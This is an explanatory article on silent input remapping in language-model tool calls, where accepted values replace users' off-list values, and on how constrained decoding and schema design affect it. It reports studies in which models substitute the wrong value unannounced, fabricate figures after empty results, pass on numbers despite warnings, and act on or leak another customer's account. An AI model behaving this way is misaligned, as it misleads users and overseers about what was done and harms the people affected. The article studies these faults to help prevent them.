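# Silent input remapping in language-model tool calls

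## What silent input remapping is

Silent input remapping is a fault in systems that let a language model operate other software. The model sends requests to a program that accepts only certain values. When a user asks for something outside those values, the model or the code around it may substitute a nearby accepted value. The program then runs normally, no component reports an error, and neither the user nor the operator is told of the change.

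### From request to result

A tool call is a structured request in which a language model names a function and gives its arguments for other software to execute. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, the model only writes the request. The developer's application, or in some cases Anthropic's servers, runs the operation and sends the result back into the conversation.

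The exchange starts with a schema, the machine-readable description of a tool's arguments: their names, types and permitted values. Take a constructed case, a lender that puts a chat assistant in front of its loan software. The schema might read:

```json
{
  "name": "assess_loan",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "amount": { "type": "number" },
      "employment_status": {
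        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["employed", "self_employed", "unemployed", "retired"]
      }
    },
    "required": ["amount", "employment_status"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The text is JSON, a common format for structured data, and the notation is JSON Schema. JSON Schema's *Enumerated and constant values* defines an enum as a finite set of acceptable values for a property. The enum here has four values.

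An applicant writes that she wants to borrow 8,000 euros and that she is on unpaid leave. The application sends her message to the model together with the schema. OpenAI, in *Function calling*, notes that its system inserts tool definitions into the system message, the block of instructions that precedes the conversation, so the model reads the enum as text like everything else. Its reply is text too. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, an essay on malformed tool calls, calls the mechanism rather crude: training has taught the model to emit a certain format, and the software on the other side interprets that format as a call. For the loan request the model writes:

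```json
{
  "name": "assess_loan",
  "arguments": { "amount": 8000, "employment_status": "employed" }
}
```

The call then goes to the harness, the software that runs the model in a loop, parses its tool calls, executes them and returns the results. Parsing turns the text into data, and validation compares the data with the schema. In *Gecko* (2026), a simulation environment for tool calls, the validator checks that every required field is present and that there are no undeclared fields. It also checks types, numeric bounds, enums and string patterns, and reports which constraint failed. The loan call would pass all these checks. The harness executes it, the lender's software returns an approval, and the model tells the applicant that the loan was approved.

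The call is valid but wrong because, under this lender's rules, "employed" means that the applicant draws a wage now and "unemployed" means that she has no job to go back to, and neither is true of her. The schema doesn't include these rules, and Anthropic points out that the model receives only a tool's schema and results, never its implementation.

A stricter validator would not have helped. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a work-in-progress draft of the specification, requires a validation keyword to accept or reject an input based only on the schema and the input, so a validator cannot check whether a woman is earning a wage this month. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) distinguishes interface misuse, where a call breaks the schema, from semantic misuse, where a call satisfies the schema but is inappropriate for the task. The loan call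 contains no interface misuse. In the paper's pilot, formal schemas reduced interface misuse but not semantic misuse. The pilot used one very small model that completed none of its tasks, so the result is weak evidence about current systems, but the distinction still holds.

### Where the value changes

The applicant's words, "on unpaid leave", are the source value, which is the value as given by the user or in the input document, before any conversion. They are also an off-list value, which is a value the tool's list of accepted values doesn't include. An off-list value can appear in the request or in the model's call, and remapping works differently in each.

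In the loan case it stands in the request, and the model writes a listed value instead. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, a study of how commercial services respond to values they do not recognise, recorded the same thing with cars. One search tool described its condition argument as "used or new". The researchers had models look for certified pre-owned cars, and in 23 calls out of 23 the models wrote "used". The service returned 21 plausible rows of the wrong cars. (The authors are affiliated with the gateway through which they reached these services, and they declare the interest. The wording of the models' calls does not obviously depend on it.)

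In the other form, the model writes a value that describes the applicant more closely, "on_unpaid_leave". Models sometimes write unlisted values even when the schema declares an enum. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* has an entry for "Parameter values outside your enum", and Li and colleagues counted 3 such calls in 395. A harness that validates the input first would reject the call. But a developer who wants fewer failed calls may have added a routine that picks the most similar listed string, or a rule that sends every unknown status to a default. If that default is "employed", the software has done the remapping. Ronacher found a good deal of silent repair in the client code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, though the repairs he lists concern argument names, types and broken characters more than meanings.

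The lender's software receives the same bytes either way, but the two forms need different fixes. When software makes the change, the model's raw output still contains the off-list value, so a check placed before the substitution will catch it. When the model makes the change, the off-list value never reaches the harness, so a rule that rejects off-list values can't detect the change. Constrained decoding, which blocks unlisted output during generation, also lets the model choose the wrong listed value.

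### Two tests

Software constantly converts values, and most conversions are harmless or necessary. A conversion is remapping if it changes the value's meaning, and normalisation if it changes only the form. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a booking system that needs a whole number of passengers, for which a model might write "two" or "2". Converting either string to the number 2 is normalisation, because the meaning stays the same.

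The size of an edit is a poor guide to how much it matters. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026), a paper on verifying tool-call arguments, gives the example of a user who asks for an alarm at 5 in the afternoon. The correct value is 17:00, but a real model wrote 15:00. That value is just as well formed and differs by only one digit, but it sets the alarm two hours early.

Li and colleagues turned this question into a mechanical procedure. They sent a service an accepted value, then a variant such as a different spelling, and compared the number of results and the identities of the first five rows. If both matched, they recorded the variant as normalised and counted that as correct behaviour. As they acknowledge, the procedure cannot detect the car case, because "used" is a valid value with results of its own. Detecting it requires a comparison with what the caller intended, so the first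 test has to start from the source value, which someone must have kept.

Whether a conversion preserves meaning also depends on what the tool does with the value. Converting "England" to the country code GB is harmless on a form that estimates international postage, but it is a mistake in a tool that selects the governing law for a contract, because GB also covers Scotland, which has its own legal system. A workable test is whether the person who gave the source value would accept the new one as what she meant if she saw it and knew what the tool would do with it.

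The second test is whether the call, the answer or the log, read alone, shows that the value changed. If any of them does, the change is signalled; otherwise it is silent. Silent remapping therefore means replacing an off-list value with an accepted one of different meaning, with no sign of the change in the call, the answer or the log.

Different people read those three things, and a line in the log doesn't inform an applicant who sees only the answer. It is less clear whether a remapping is silent when a stored transcript has "on unpaid leave" in one place and "employed" in another. An investigator who already suspects a mismatch can find it, but nothing marks the change for anyone else, so it is safer to count the remapping as silent.

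Warning only the model is not enough either. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) plainly warned agents that a number returned by a tool had failed a consistency check. The agents reported the number anyway in 64.4% of the warned runs, and only 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. These warnings concerned faulty results, not remapped inputs, but there is little reason to expect models to pass on warnings about inputs more reliably.

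Rejecting an invalid value leaves much less doubt about what happened to it than silently changing it does. In an example from the developer documentation of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, a call sends "California" to a weather-alert tool whose state argument allows two characters. The software rejects the call before the tool's own code runs, and the model receives an error that names the argument and the limit. If the model then sends "CA", it has normalised the value itself, and a reader can see how from a log of both calls.

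Here are the tests applied to four short examples, with the typo in two versions:

| Source value | Value the tool receives | Did the meaning change? | Can anyone tell? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "United Kingdom" | GB | No | No | Normalisation |
| "Viena", in a hotel tool that lists Vienna | Vienna | No | No | Normalisation |
| "Viena", in a hotel tool that lists Siena but not Vienna | Siena | Yes | No | Silent remapping |
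| KB-200, a retired keyboard code | KB-210, its successor | Yes | Yes, the order confirmation names both | Signalled remapping |
| "on unpaid leave" | employed | Yes | No | Silent remapping |

The misspelt city is one letter away from both Vienna and Siena. A routine that measures only string similarity will correct the typo to Vienna in the hotel tool that lists Vienna, but will change it to Siena, with the same confidence score, in the tool that lists Siena and not Vienna. Typo correction therefore counts as normalisation only if the intended value is on the list.

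Replacing a retired product code is normalisation if the manufacturer simply renumbered an unchanged keyboard. If KB-210 has a different layout or price, the customer is getting a different product, even though the catalogue recommends it as the replacement. The confirmation in the table keeps the swap from being silent, but the customer may still want to cancel.

The loan case fails both tests, and failure does more harm in automated decisions like this one because there may be no person to check the call before it affects the outcome. The same substitution can then decide the application of everyone who gives the same answer. The applicant cannot contest the substituted value because she never saw it, and a lender legally required to explain the decision would base the explanation on a false record.

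### Related faults

Several other faults produce similar symptoms but need different repairs. An invented argument has no source value. Anthropic, in *Tool use with Claude*, warns that a model asked "What's the weather?" without a location might fill in "New York, NY". The rate of invention varies widely between models. When Li and colleagues exposed all twenty arguments of one search tool, two models filled in a value they had no basis for in every call, while five others never did. If the loan applicant had written nothing about work and the model had entered "employed", that would be invention, and the thing to investigate would be why the applicant wasn't asked. When a value is missing, leaving the argument at its default can be correct. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, a user asks for details of someone's internships without naming an organisation, and the correct argument is the schema's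 default, "Not specified".

A value can also be dropped without being replaced. In a silent drop, a server ignores an argument it does not recognize and reports success. Li and colleagues sent a people-search service a company size of "51-200" instead of the expected "51,200" and got 160,884 records, the same number as with no size filter. Dip and colleagues found that 3 of 15 public research services dropped a filter when its value contained a typo. Code around the model can have much the same effect before the call is sent. *QMUL_AK at AISA-ArabicFC* (2026) describes an Arabic tool-calling system that removes any value outside the enum from the model's call and keeps the rest. In the loan tool, where the status field is required, such a removal would cause an error if validation came afterwards. If the field were optional, the call would go through without part of what the user asked for.

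A fabricated result arises later in the exchange, after the tool has returned nothing usable. In tests by Li and colleagues, one model received an empty result and answered that "5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies", a figure from its training data. Across the 94 runs that ended on an empty result, 12% of the answers contained an invented figure. Correcting the arguments may prevent some empty results, but it does not stop a model from making up an answer when the result is empty. For example, the loan tool could record "on unpaid leave" word for word and then time out before reaching a decision, and the model could still tell the applicant that her loan was approved.

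## When the model picks the nearest listed value

In the loan case, the model itself changed unpaid leave to employment, although no rule required it. This fault, in which a model weakens a request to the nearest thing the documented values can express, is called a semantic downgrade. Li and colleagues introduced the term in *SilentProbe*, and their experiments are the most direct evidence of what models write when a user's words don't match a tool's vocabulary.

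### What models sent to live services

The researchers surveyed published service descriptions, sent deliberately altered requests to commercial services, and ran an experiment with language models. In the experiment, they gave twelve models from eight families an ordinary task and a tool, then executed whatever call the model wrote. They reached the models through OpenRouter, a gateway to many developers' models, and the services through Monid, a platform that puts many vendors behind one key and one request format. They didn't simulate any responses, because a simulator relies on a service's documentation, which doesn't cover cases where the server ignores a value.

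The main tests used arguments that accept only certain terms, which the service's schema doesn't list. The researchers found the accepted terms by trying candidates one at a time, so their lists may be incomplete. They wrote the tasks in everyday English without the vendors' own terms, as in "Find information security staff at US companies." They also showed the models only the three relevant arguments, so that invented values in other fields couldn't make a call fail. Of 864 attempts, 815 produced a call and 799 could be scored. Most of the missing calls were from Llama 3.3, which did not use the tool in 44 of its 72 attempts.

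With the vendors' published schemas, the outcome depended on how much of the accepted vocabulary the description listed. A people-search service described its department argument as "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'", which gives only one of the eighteen accepted terms. The models missed the accepted term in all 88 attempts. They wrote sensible words such as "information security", for which the service uses "it", and got back a success status and zero rows. These calls show that models with no list to choose from write the user's concept in their own words. This isn't silent remapping, because the call keeps the user's meaning.

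The models rarely recovered after picking the nearest listed value. The researchers fed the results back to the models in 192 longer runs, of which 94 ended on zero rows. In 11 of those 94, the model tried another value but never found the right one. In one run, the model tried "information security", then "security", then "cybersecurity", and each returned zero rows. In another, it dropped the filter and received 42,619,384 records. In 41% of the 94 runs, the model stated in its final answer that no such people exist, sometimes with a caveat.

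When the description spelled out the terms, the same models failed in only 9 of 178 attempts. (The paper's abstract gives 88 to 91% correct, lower than the 95% these counts imply.) The models wrote the service's term "valid" in all 23 attempts when asked for people with "verified" email addresses. For "catch-all" addresses, which belong to domains that accept mail for any name, they wrote "accept_all" in 22 of 23 attempts.

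The models didn't need a description when the values came from a public standard. Another service's documentation lists no values for the language argument, and the service returns nothing for full language names, yet every model wrote "en", "es" or "fr". These codes come from ISO 639-1, which is common on the web, so the models could guess them.

### The car search

Li and colleagues found the semantic downgrade when they repeated the experiment with two more vendors. In 384 attempts and 355 calls, they got no silently empty results. But in one vendor's car search, all 23 calls asked for "used" cars when the task was to find certified pre-owned cars, which are used cars that a manufacturer or dealer has inspected and usually sells with a warranty.

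The service accepts "cpo" for these cars, but its description mentions only "used or new". The more literal values "certified" and "certified_pre_owned" both return zero rows. A model working from this description could guess the undocumented abbreviation, get an empty result, or broaden the request to "used". An empty result might make a careful reader suspect a problem, whereas a page of used cars looks like a successful search.

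The 23 downgrades made up about one in eight of the 179 calls that the models wrote from the two vendors' published schemas. That share depends on which tasks the researchers chose, so it can't be used to estimate how often downgrades happen in everyday use.

### How far the study reaches

Many of the counted calls are not independent. Models tended to write identical arguments, so the 815 calls came down to 44 distinct requests, and the 88 misses came from putting a few task sentences to twelve models several times. The paper's very small p-values are calculated as if these were independent observations. Agreement among twelve models is still evidence about models, but it is little evidence of how many descriptions have this effect. The downgrade result is narrower still, because it comes from one task, one argument and one service.

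The experiments with models cover three vendors. All the services were read-only and cost at most two US cents per call, so the results include no downgrades in bookings, payments or credit decisions. The models ran through a gateway rather than their developers' own interfaces, and the gateway could alter how a request reaches them.

The authors declare a commercial interest in Monid, whose operator they are affiliated with. They argue that the findings are unflattering to the vendors behind the platform and that the survey also covered 2,501 public service descriptions from elsewhere. This answers only part of the concern, because they recommend machine-readable schemas with a validator in front of the vendor, and Monid provides such a validator. But they released the transcripts and put the cost of the whole study at under 8 dollars, so a sceptic can repeat it.

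### Why a listed value wins

A language model continues the text in front of it, and the schema is part of that text. Once the context contains "used or new", "used" becomes a much more likely continuation than an abbreviation that doesn't appear there. Measurements by Li and colleagues support this explanation. When they gave the models the department tool again with the accepted terms added as an enum, the misses fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89, so a visible list changes what models write. The comparison doesn't show whether a model that picks a poorly fitting value has failed to detect the misfit or has detected it and picked the value anyway.

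Multiple-choice tests give partial evidence of how models behave when no listed value is correct. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice mathematics questions and told models to reply ABSTAIN if no remaining option was valid. Models lost a point for a wrong choice but not for abstaining. Nine models still chose a listed option in 9.9% to 52.2% of their responses, with GPT-5 at 11.6% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 20.7%. Not knowing the answer explains little of this, because GPT-5 still chose a listed option 10.2% of the time on questions it had answered correctly in every earlier run.

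Changing the wording of the instruction affected the results, while changing the size of the penalty made hardly any difference. On questions that Gemini 3.0 Flash could reliably solve, it chose an invalid option 9.1% of the time when the prompt explicitly mentioned that there might be no valid one, and 31.2% when the prompt mentioned only the penalty. Most tool prompts mention neither. The tendency to choose an invalid option probably carries over to tool schemas, but the percentages don't, because they come from exam questions and models are trained on many exams in which one option is always right.

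The format of the call is another likely cause, though the evidence is much thinner. The loan schema requires a status and accepts only four unqualified strings, so the model has nowhere to write "employed, but not earning at the moment". Making the field optional may not help, because the model may fill it in anyway. *CASCADE* (2026), which describes a system for predicting the effects of perturbations in regulatory networks, reports a small test of this. The system had a check that would fire when the model left the type of perturbation unset. In six calls, covering three ambiguous queries on two models, the model always supplied a concrete type, so the check never fired. The paper suggests an explicit "unspecified" value but doesn't test one. Six calls are too few to generalize from, but they are a reason to be cautious about relying on empty fields.

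Other results suggest that giving a model a way to express doubt may help only when it also has some reason to doubt. Dip and colleagues told agents they could answer "cannot be determined". After a warning that a tool's result had failed a check, this permission cut wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%, although individual models ranged from 0% to 59%. Without the warning, a prompt with the same permission changed almost nothing. These results are for final answers, not tool arguments.

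How close the listed values are to the true one also matters. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) reports tests in which every correct choice was missing from the list and "none of the above" was available. Models selected "none of the above" in 93% to 100% of cases when the remaining choices were random, but in only 7% to 37% on a dataset of European Court of Human Rights cases, where each case kept its own plausible wrong choices. The outlet seems to work best when the listed values are easy to rule out. This is a concern for the loan tool, because "employed" is much closer to unpaid leave than a random string would be.

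The most popular explanation is training, though for argument values this is still a conjecture. Suppose a developer trains a model on tool tasks and rewards it for finishing them. An unlisted value produces an error and no reward. Asking the user leads to a reward only if the training setup includes someone to answer. A nearby listed value lets the call run, and if the automatic grader checks only that the call ran, the model gets the full reward. Developers of commercial models mostly don't publish their rewards in enough detail for outsiders to check this explanation. *When2Call* (2025) reports that most public datasets also favor making a call, with many examples of calling a tool when tools are present and considerably fewer of not calling one.

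The closest experiment concerns the choice of tool. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, asked models questions that needed a tool they didn't have, and counted how often the model made one up. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, did so in 34.8% of cases. The rate rose to 41.4% after reinforcement learning on tool tasks, and to 90.2% when the same training also required the model to write out its reasoning before acting. Training on school mathematics, without tools, also raised the rate. Rewarding successful tool use therefore made this model more likely to act without a proper tool, but most of the increase came with the reasoning step, which a simple explanation based on rewards doesn't predict. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on argument values.

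Training can also teach a model to reject input that matches nothing on its list. Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Tickets, Wrong Orders*, trained a very small model to turn typed pizza orders into structured tickets, and 30% of its training examples were off-menu requests with "?" as the correct output. The trained model answered "?" to all 14 off-menu probes. It also wrote well-formed but wrong tickets for 49 of 1,357 real orders (3.6%) and refused 27 real orders. The off-menu inputs that the paper mentions, such as greetings and "two large horses", are unlike anything on a pizza menu. It is less clear whether the same training would stop a model from entering a similar topping when the menu lacks the one requested, which is closer to the loan case.

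*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks. One version of each task was safe to carry out, and the other contained a reason to refuse or ask, such as a missing parameter or a tool that couldn't do the job. The best model handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and a model's skill at completing tasks predicted little about its ability to refuse or ask when it should. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

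### When the nearest value is good enough

Models would be much less useful if they never translated a user's words into a tool's terms. Turning "verified" into "valid" is normalisation, because in an email search both words mean that the address passed a check.

In the same experiment, models asked to find vice presidents wrote "executive" in 20 of 22 attempts, which Li and colleagues scored as correct. As far as they could tell, the service's seniority terms were "junior", "senior" and "executive", and "vp" returned nothing, so "executive" was the best value available. But chief executives and finance directors are executives too, so the search also returns people the user didn't ask for. The model replaced a narrow category with a broader one, just as it did in the car search when it replaced certified pre-owned cars with used cars. The study counts the car search as a failure and this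 one as a success because the car service had a better value available and the people search apparently did not.

That is a reasonable way to score a model, which can't pick a value that doesn't exist, but it misjudges the result for the user, who still gets the wrong people or cars. The enum's success may also hide some of these errors. Every word for engineering that the researchers list as tried ("engineering", "technical" and a combination of the two) returned nothing, so a model that had to choose an accepted department for engineers probably chose a related one, such as "it" or "product". A count of silent failures wouldn't include that.

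It helps builders of such a system to check how the new category relates to the old one. A broader value keeps the right records among the results. The model can then filter the rows if they show job titles, or say in its answer that the tool only searches for executives in general. But if the request limits the number of rows, as the study's tasks did with "at most 3", the results may omit the right records, since all three executives might be finance directors. A narrower value is worse because it excludes some of the right records and the output doesn't show that they are missing. Some replacements are neither broader nor narrower. "Employed", as the lender uses the word, excludes the loan applicant entirely, so there is nothing to filter afterwards.

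If the value is too broad, a search gives the user some extra results to read, but a tool that emails everyone it finds or sets an interest rate causes harm before anyone reads the result.

### Misspelt names and order numbers

Typos in ordinary words, such as "marketting", are easy to correct because only one English word fits. Typos in names and numbers are much harder to catch, because a misspelt surname is often someone else's correctly spelt surname, and an order number has no meaning that would reveal a mistake.

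A six-digit order number has 54 neighbours that differ from it in exactly one digit (six positions, nine other digits in each). If a shop has used half of all six-digit numbers, about 27 of those neighbours are real orders, nearly all placed by other customers. Picking the nearest valid number is then close to picking one of those customers' orders at random.

A model usually needs a list of candidates to make such a correction, because it doesn't know which orders exist. The candidates come from an earlier tool result, the conversation, or a search function that tolerates spelling mistakes. Whether correction is sensible depends on their source. Suppose a customer has logged in, the tool has returned her three open orders, and she types a number with two digits swapped. Matching it to the one order it resembles is probably right, and she can object if the confirmation shows the number. If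 the candidates come from the whole customer database, the same kind of matching can open a stranger's record.

No published study appears to measure how often models turn a misspelt name or a mistyped order number into another person's record. The closest experiments use correctly spelt names that fit more than one record. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested five models on 60 such tasks, including emailing "Alex" when several people could be meant. The agents never picked the wrong tool, but the methods that acted directly chose the wrong person or record in 24% to 26% of runs. Methods that had to identify the target before acting reduced this to zero, but completed fewer tasks because they stopped to ask. The tasks were written to be confusing, so a quarter is not the error rate to expect in normal use.

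Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, modified an existing benchmark in which agents handle requests to an online shop. In 87 tasks, they added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the one making the request. The benchmark's lookup function returns only the first match. When that match was the wrong customer, 13 agents changed her records or used her payment method in 23.2% of 1,131 conversations, mostly without questioning whether they had the right account. In 92.7% of the conversations, they revealed some of her data to the person asking.

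Newer models are more careful, but only when the tool's output indicates that there is another match. In a separate set of tasks, Zhao and colleagues had a search return one flight reservation and a count of two matches. Pooled across such tasks, 36 earlier agents acted on the returned record in 54% of runs. Claude Opus 5.5 and two recent GPT models looked up the second record and never acted without asking. When the search returned one record and no count, the newest models acted almost as if only one record existed. The two of them tested in the online shop wrote to the wrong account in about one in five conversations.

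A misspelt name that happens to match one other customer also returns a single record, with nothing to suggest that it's the wrong one. Agents would probably treat it the same way, though this is an inference from the name collisions and not a result.

The remedy that worked best in the shop was to check a second detail. The researchers changed the lookup so that it returned an account only after the user gave a matching street address. This made wrong-account changes impossible for a truthful user who knew their address, and the agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one such customer. Showing the possible matches and asking which one the user meant was friendlier, but it is helpful only if all the accounts belong to that user, because otherwise it leaks information. Even with house numbers masked, agents told the user the other customer's street name in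 nearly two thirds of the conversations where this could happen.

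## When constrained decoding leaves only listed values

In the car search, the models could have written "certified" but wrote "used". Constrained decoding makes "certified" impossible to write, because it blocks every token that would break the schema at each step of generation. The call then always has the right form, but it can contain a status to which the model assigned a low probability.

### How the decoder blocks a value

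A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities just before the pick. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes the method. The software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are valid, and then repeats four steps:

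1. A parser records how far the text has got in the grammar. After `"employment_status": "`, its state is "inside the status value, nothing written yet".
2. From that state, the parser works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text. For the loan tool, these are the tokens that begin one of the four statuses.
3. A mask sets the probability of every other token to zero, and the software rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
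4. The software picks a token, either at random according to the new probabilities or by taking the likeliest, and adds it to the text.

For an allowed token t, the new probability is

```
p'(t) = p(t) / (sum of p over all allowed tokens)
```

In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) call the sum in the denominator the feasible mass. If it is 0.98, the mask changes almost nothing, but if it is 0.02, the mask multiplies the probability of each surviving token by 50, even if that token fits the request poorly.

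### The loan case in numbers

Suppose the model is about to write the applicant's status after reading that she is on unpaid leave. The probabilities in the second column below are invented for illustration.

| Value | Without a mask | Rescaled over whole values | Masked token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| unpaid_leave | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| on_leave | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| employed | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
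| unemployed | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| self_employed | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| retired | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The third column shows the probabilities if the software deletes the two unlisted values and rescales the other four. Those four had a combined probability of 0.15, so "employed" goes from 0.10 to 0.10/0.15, or 0.67. It is still five times as likely as "unemployed."

Real decoders mask tokens, though, so the result depends on how the model's vocabulary splits words. Suppose "un" is a token. Its probability is 0.72 because it begins both "unpaid_leave" and "unemployed". The parser allows it because "unemployed" is on the list, and blocks only the start of "on_leave". That leaves a feasible mass of 0.85, so the probability of "un" rises to 0.72/0.85 ≈ 0.85. At the next step, the model gives most of the probability to "paid", but the parser permits only the rest of "unemployed". The decoder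 therefore outputs "unemployed", which had a 2% probability under the model, about 85% of the time, or every time if the software always takes the most likely token.

The two columns differ because the mask checks only whether a token can lead to a listed value, not how likely it is to do so. Most of the probability of "un" came from "unpaid_leave", and masking shifts it to "unemployed". Reddy and colleagues give a general formula in which masking divides the original probability of a valid text by the feasible mass at each step. For "unemployed", this is 0.02/(0.85 × 0.0278), or 0.85 again.

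Neither "employed" nor "unemployed" is true of this applicant, but the choice between them probably determines whether she gets a loan. That choice can depend on the spelling of a category that doesn't apply to her. If the lender renamed "unemployed" to "jobless" and changed nothing else, the parser would block "un" at the first step and "employed" would have the highest probability, at 0.67.

A decoder can avoid this distortion by weighting each token by the chance that the text will end up valid. Researchers have called this approach grammar-aligned decoding since 2024. It's easy with four short values, because the software can score all four in full. A long output has too many possible continuations to score, so the software has to estimate the chance. Even a perfect correction only reproduces the third column, where "employed" ranks highest.

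Numeric limits can have the same effect. Suppose the loan schema caps a whole-number amount at 50,000, the decoder enforces the cap, and each digit is a token. An applicant asks for 80,000. After "8000", another zero would exceed the cap, so the decoder has to end the number there and the application is submitted for 8,000.

Real models usually give listed values more probability than the invented example does, because they have read the schema. Li and colleagues saw very few unlisted values. In OpenAI's 2024 benchmark of complex schemas, a model trained to follow schemas matched them 93% of the time without constrained decoding. If the model already gives "employed" a probability of 0.95, the mask changes little, and the error is an ordinary semantic downgrade.

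The mask matters most when the model would otherwise have written an off-list value, and in those cases it also hides the evidence. If an unconstrained model writes "unpaid_leave", the developer sees a validation error. With the mask, the raw output contains only "unemployed". An operator who runs the decoder could log the feasible mass and treat a low figure inside a value as a warning. In the loan example, the first step would look normal at 0.85, and only the second, at 0.03, would reveal the problem. The warning would miss any case where the model downgraded the value without the mask forcing it.

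### What strict mode promises

Providers offer constrained decoding as strict mode. OpenAI describes tool calls without strict mode as "best effort" and recommends always enabling it. In its guide to structured outputs, OpenAI tells developers they need not worry about the model "hallucinating an invalid enum value". Anthropic likewise guarantees that the input to a strict tool follows the tool's schema.

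Both companies document exceptions. A model may refuse a request for safety reasons, and the refusal doesn't have to follow the schema. A response that reaches its length limit may stop in the middle of the JSON. A schema that uses unsupported features produces an error before the model writes anything. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists recursive schemas and numeric bounds as unsupported, so a cap on the loan amount would have to be checked elsewhere. OpenAI supports numeric bounds on most models, but it limits a schema to 1,000 enum values in total. A shop with 5,000 product codes can't list them all, so the mask can't limit that field to the shop's codes.

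These failures are fairly easy to notice, but changes in capitalisation are less obvious. Anthropic warns that, even in strict tools, a string may differ from the listed value in capitalisation without causing an error. In its example, the list contains "Conversation topic 3", but the model may return "Conversation Topic 3". It advises ignoring case when comparing values and avoiding lists in which two values differ only in case. Elsewhere, its documentation says that strict mode removes the need to validate calls, which is too strong a claim given this exception.

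OpenAI has narrowed one of its exceptions to strict mode. In 2024 it warned that strict mode was incompatible with parallel calls, where a model calls several functions in one turn. In its current guide, it says only that strict mode is off for such calls when the model is fine-tuned, meaning the developer has trained it further on their own examples.

None of these exceptions covers an applicant on unpaid leave, because "employed" is a valid output. OpenAI's structured outputs guide comes closest to a warning. It says that the model will always try to follow the schema and may hallucinate if the input is completely unrelated to it. The guide suggests telling the model to return empty parameters or a particular sentence when the input doesn't fit, but this works only if the schema permits such an answer. The loan schema has no empty status, so the decoder would block the response specified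 in the prompt. Unpaid leave is also clearly related to employment, so a model given this instruction might not apply it.

Strict mode constrains only the arguments of a call. By default, OpenAI's models can answer in ordinary text without calling a function, so the model could ask the applicant what her leave means for her income. But if the developer uses the setting that forces a call to the loan tool, the model must enter one of four statuses.

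### Does the mask make answers worse?

Two papers from 2026 measured how constrained decoding affects correctness. They show how often a valid output can be wrong, but not how often a mask remaps an off-list value, because both used tasks where the schema allowed the right answer.

Reddy and colleagues tested six open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on three sets of maths problems and one of logic problems. On one maths set, the largest model answered 76.0% of problems correctly with a plain prompt, 70.8% when the prompt described the required JSON, and 47.6% when the decoder also enforced the format. The other five models also lost much more accuracy from enforcement than from the description.

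The paper attributes such errors to low feasible mass. A model that would normally begin with prose gives little probability to an opening brace, so the mask forces it into text it would hardly ever have written. In the paper's example, the model must solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return a single answer field. The constrained model writes 27, the value of 2x − 1, instead of the correct answer, 14.

Much of this loss probably has a simpler cause. Forcing the opening brace and field name makes the model answer at once, with no room for working, and 27 is the value someone would have reached halfway through the problem. Every valid answer starts with them, so forcing them can't favour 27 over 14 in the way that "un" favoured "unemployed". An employment status needs much less working than an equation, so we can infer little about the loan tool from the size of the drop.

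In the paper's remedy, the model first writes a draft without format constraints, then a second, constrained pass reads the draft and fills in the format. Averaged over all models and tasks, accuracy rose from 32.9% under ordinary constrained decoding to 43.5%. On the maths set above, the largest model reached 58.6%, about halfway back to 70.8%. Current models that reason before they answer already do something similar. Anthropic, for example, doesn't apply the grammar to the model's thinking.

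Writing a draft first doesn't add a missing value to the list. In the loan example, the model might write in its draft that the applicant has a job but draws no wage, so no status fits, but it would still have to choose one of the four in the second pass. The harness could at least check the draft for such a statement before running the tool.

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, studied models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Three of them worked through 1,000 short problems in each of five formats, for 15,000 outputs in all. Compared with merely asking for JSON in the prompt, enforcing a schema had these effects:

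| | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Output matches the schema | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Answer is correct | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Output is valid and correct | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Output is valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The models did poorly on these problems in either format, and the share of usable answers hardly changed. The main change was from malformed outputs to well-formed wrong ones, which a parser can't catch. A 3-billion-parameter model also fell from 39.0% to 23.7% correct, so the effect wasn't limited to the smallest models. But enforcement improved accuracy for SmolLM2, one of the three main models.

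Ray's other test is closer to a tool call. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid in both formats, but the share that would have booked the right meeting fell from 91.5% to 48.0% under the enforced schema. All 104 failures had the wrong duration, and 102 had no other error. In one, a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute one, even though the schema accepted any positive whole number of minutes.

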